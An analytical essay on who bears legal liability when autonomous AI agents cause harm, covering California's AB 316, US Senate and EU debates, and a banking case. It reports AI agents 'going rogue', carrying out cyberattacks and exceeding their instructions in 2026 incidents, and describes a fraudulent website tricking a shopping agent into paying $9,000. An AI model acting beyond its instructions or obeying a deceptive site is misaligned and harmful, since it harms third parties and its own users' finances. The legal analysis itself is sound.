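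The complaint disputes the description of AI systems as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A California law, AB 316, had already ruled out the same excuse for defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Since 1 January 2026, they may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Companies have tried arguing that their software is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada, which had suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. AB 316 prevents A, B, C and D from all blaming the software and leaving the victim with nobody to sue.

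The law does not make any of them liable, however. Defendants can still raise other defences and bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer may still argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen what its agent did, which is close to the forbidden defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers this well by pointing out that courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. After the published incidents of 2026, a firm can hardly claim that nobody expects agents to exceed their instructions.

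AB 316 also sets no rule for dividing the loss among developers, modifiers and users. It lists them together without ranking them, so California's ordinary rules apply. In a negligence case over an injury, each liable defendant can be made to pay all of the victim's financial losses, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and distress.

Suppose an agent that manages an apartment block turns off the heating, and a tenant becomes ill. She has $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and a jury adds $40,000 for pain. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to an integrator that is now insolvent, and 20% to the landlord who used the agent. The tenant can collect the whole $60,000 from either solvent party. She also gets $20,000 from the developer and $8,000 from the landlord for her pain, for a total of $88,000. She cannot collect the integrator's $12,000 share, even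 under AB 316.

Assigning percentages of fault remains difficult. The landlord chose to leave the heating to an agent but could not see how it made decisions, and AB 316 has no rule for weighing one fact against the other. A defendant can also blame the victim or another outside service for poor security, because evidence of other people's fault is still allowed. The parties may then argue again about who could easily have fixed the problem, this time to decide each one's share of the fault.

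### Civil and criminal liability in the US Senate

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

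The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill proposed by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, is one example of how civil liability might work. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs and missing warnings. Deployers would be liable like developers if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. This resembles the EU's approach to modification. A customer who gave an agent an ordinary task would not face this liability.

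Criminal liability is harder to apply to these incidents. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but an agent can break in without anyone intending it. Congress could make it a crime to run dangerous models without specified safeguards, which people can choose not to do. Prosecuting a user for what an agent did after a harmless request would be much harder to justify. Fear of prison might make users more careful, but most of them don't know enough for that care to prevent harm.

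Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties. Under a negligence rule, victims bear whatever harm remains after everyone has been careful. American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting, that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when done carefully. Testing a model's hacking abilities with its safeguards removed looks more like blasting than like using an agent to book a train. The analogy is imperfect, because those rules mainly concern physical harm, but it supports strict liability for developers' experiments and negligence for ordinary users.

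### The European debate after the withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would have helped people suing for fault under national law, without making anyone strictly liable. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output.

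The incidents of 2026 reopened the question of AI liability, which the European Parliament debated on 22 October. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as makers of other products do. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes. She wants a law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

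Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agent attacks. It is reasonable to want to see how those powers work before adding another law.

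The centre-right is not united, though. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who belongs to Kokalari's political group, is among the members who see gaps in the law. Uuk said these members worry that European people and businesses are not fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm.

The critics have the better argument about compensation. Fines under the AI Act don't pay for a victim's repairs. The Product Liability Directive would rarely help either. Companies and public agencies cannot claim under it, and a model still in a laboratory may never have reached the market. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not tests in real-world conditions.

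Reviving the old directive would not close this gap. Its rules to help claimants with evidence applied to high-risk systems, and an experimental general-purpose model often would not qualify as one. It also left national courts to decide whether the developer, the user or someone else was at fault. Van Sparrentak's version would be more useful because it covers the period in which the attacks of 2026 took place. It should include claims by businesses and say that the firm running the test answers for the harm, since the outside service cannot know whose agent it is dealing with.

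### When an agent loses its user's money

A user can also be the victim, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover lost money. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who share their login details with an agent bear such losses, and it is also blocking these agents.

Suppose a customer with $10,000 in her account asks an agent to book a $400 holiday, and a fraudulent website tricks the agent into paying $9,000. She could have prevented the loss by keeping her login to herself or by giving the agent an account with only $500 in it. Once the agent was running, she could do almost nothing, because she can't inspect it or recognise a website designed to deceive it, and the payment may take seconds.

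The company that sells the agent could make it ask the customer before any payment above $500. The bank could hold an unusual transfer, or offer separate access that lets an agent see balances but spend only a fixed amount. Both companies meet Kolt's two criteria, the ability to prevent harm and the resources to remedy it, better than the customer does.

A bank still has sound reasons to refuse a refund. It did not choose the agent, and a shared login makes the agent look like the customer, which weakens the bank's fraud checks. If the bank had to refund every such loss, careful customers would pay for those who hand out their passwords. The agent's seller also earns money from the service, while the bank may earn nothing.

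American law partly supports the bank. Federal rules normally limit what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. The limit is $50 if they report a stolen card or login quickly. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had told the bank that this person no longer had permission. It is unclear how this applies to an AI agent, because software is not a person but the company that runs it is. A customer whose agent fell for a fraud can also argue that she never gave the fraudster access. If the federal limit applies, the bank's terms cannot override it.

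The customer may then turn to the agent's seller. If the seller's terms cap liability at a year's fees, as OpenAI's did for business customers in 2025, and she pays $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 of the $9,000.

Whether it is fair to leave the loss with her depends on what the companies offered. If the bank provided limited access for agents and she shared her full password anyway, she had an easy way to prevent most of the loss. If the bank only forbade agents, her only real precaution was to avoid a product that its seller advertised as safe for shopping. In that case the seller should bear the loss, because it promised that the agent could handle money and it could have built in the request for approval. The bank should share the loss only if it let through a transfer that its own checks would normally have stopped.
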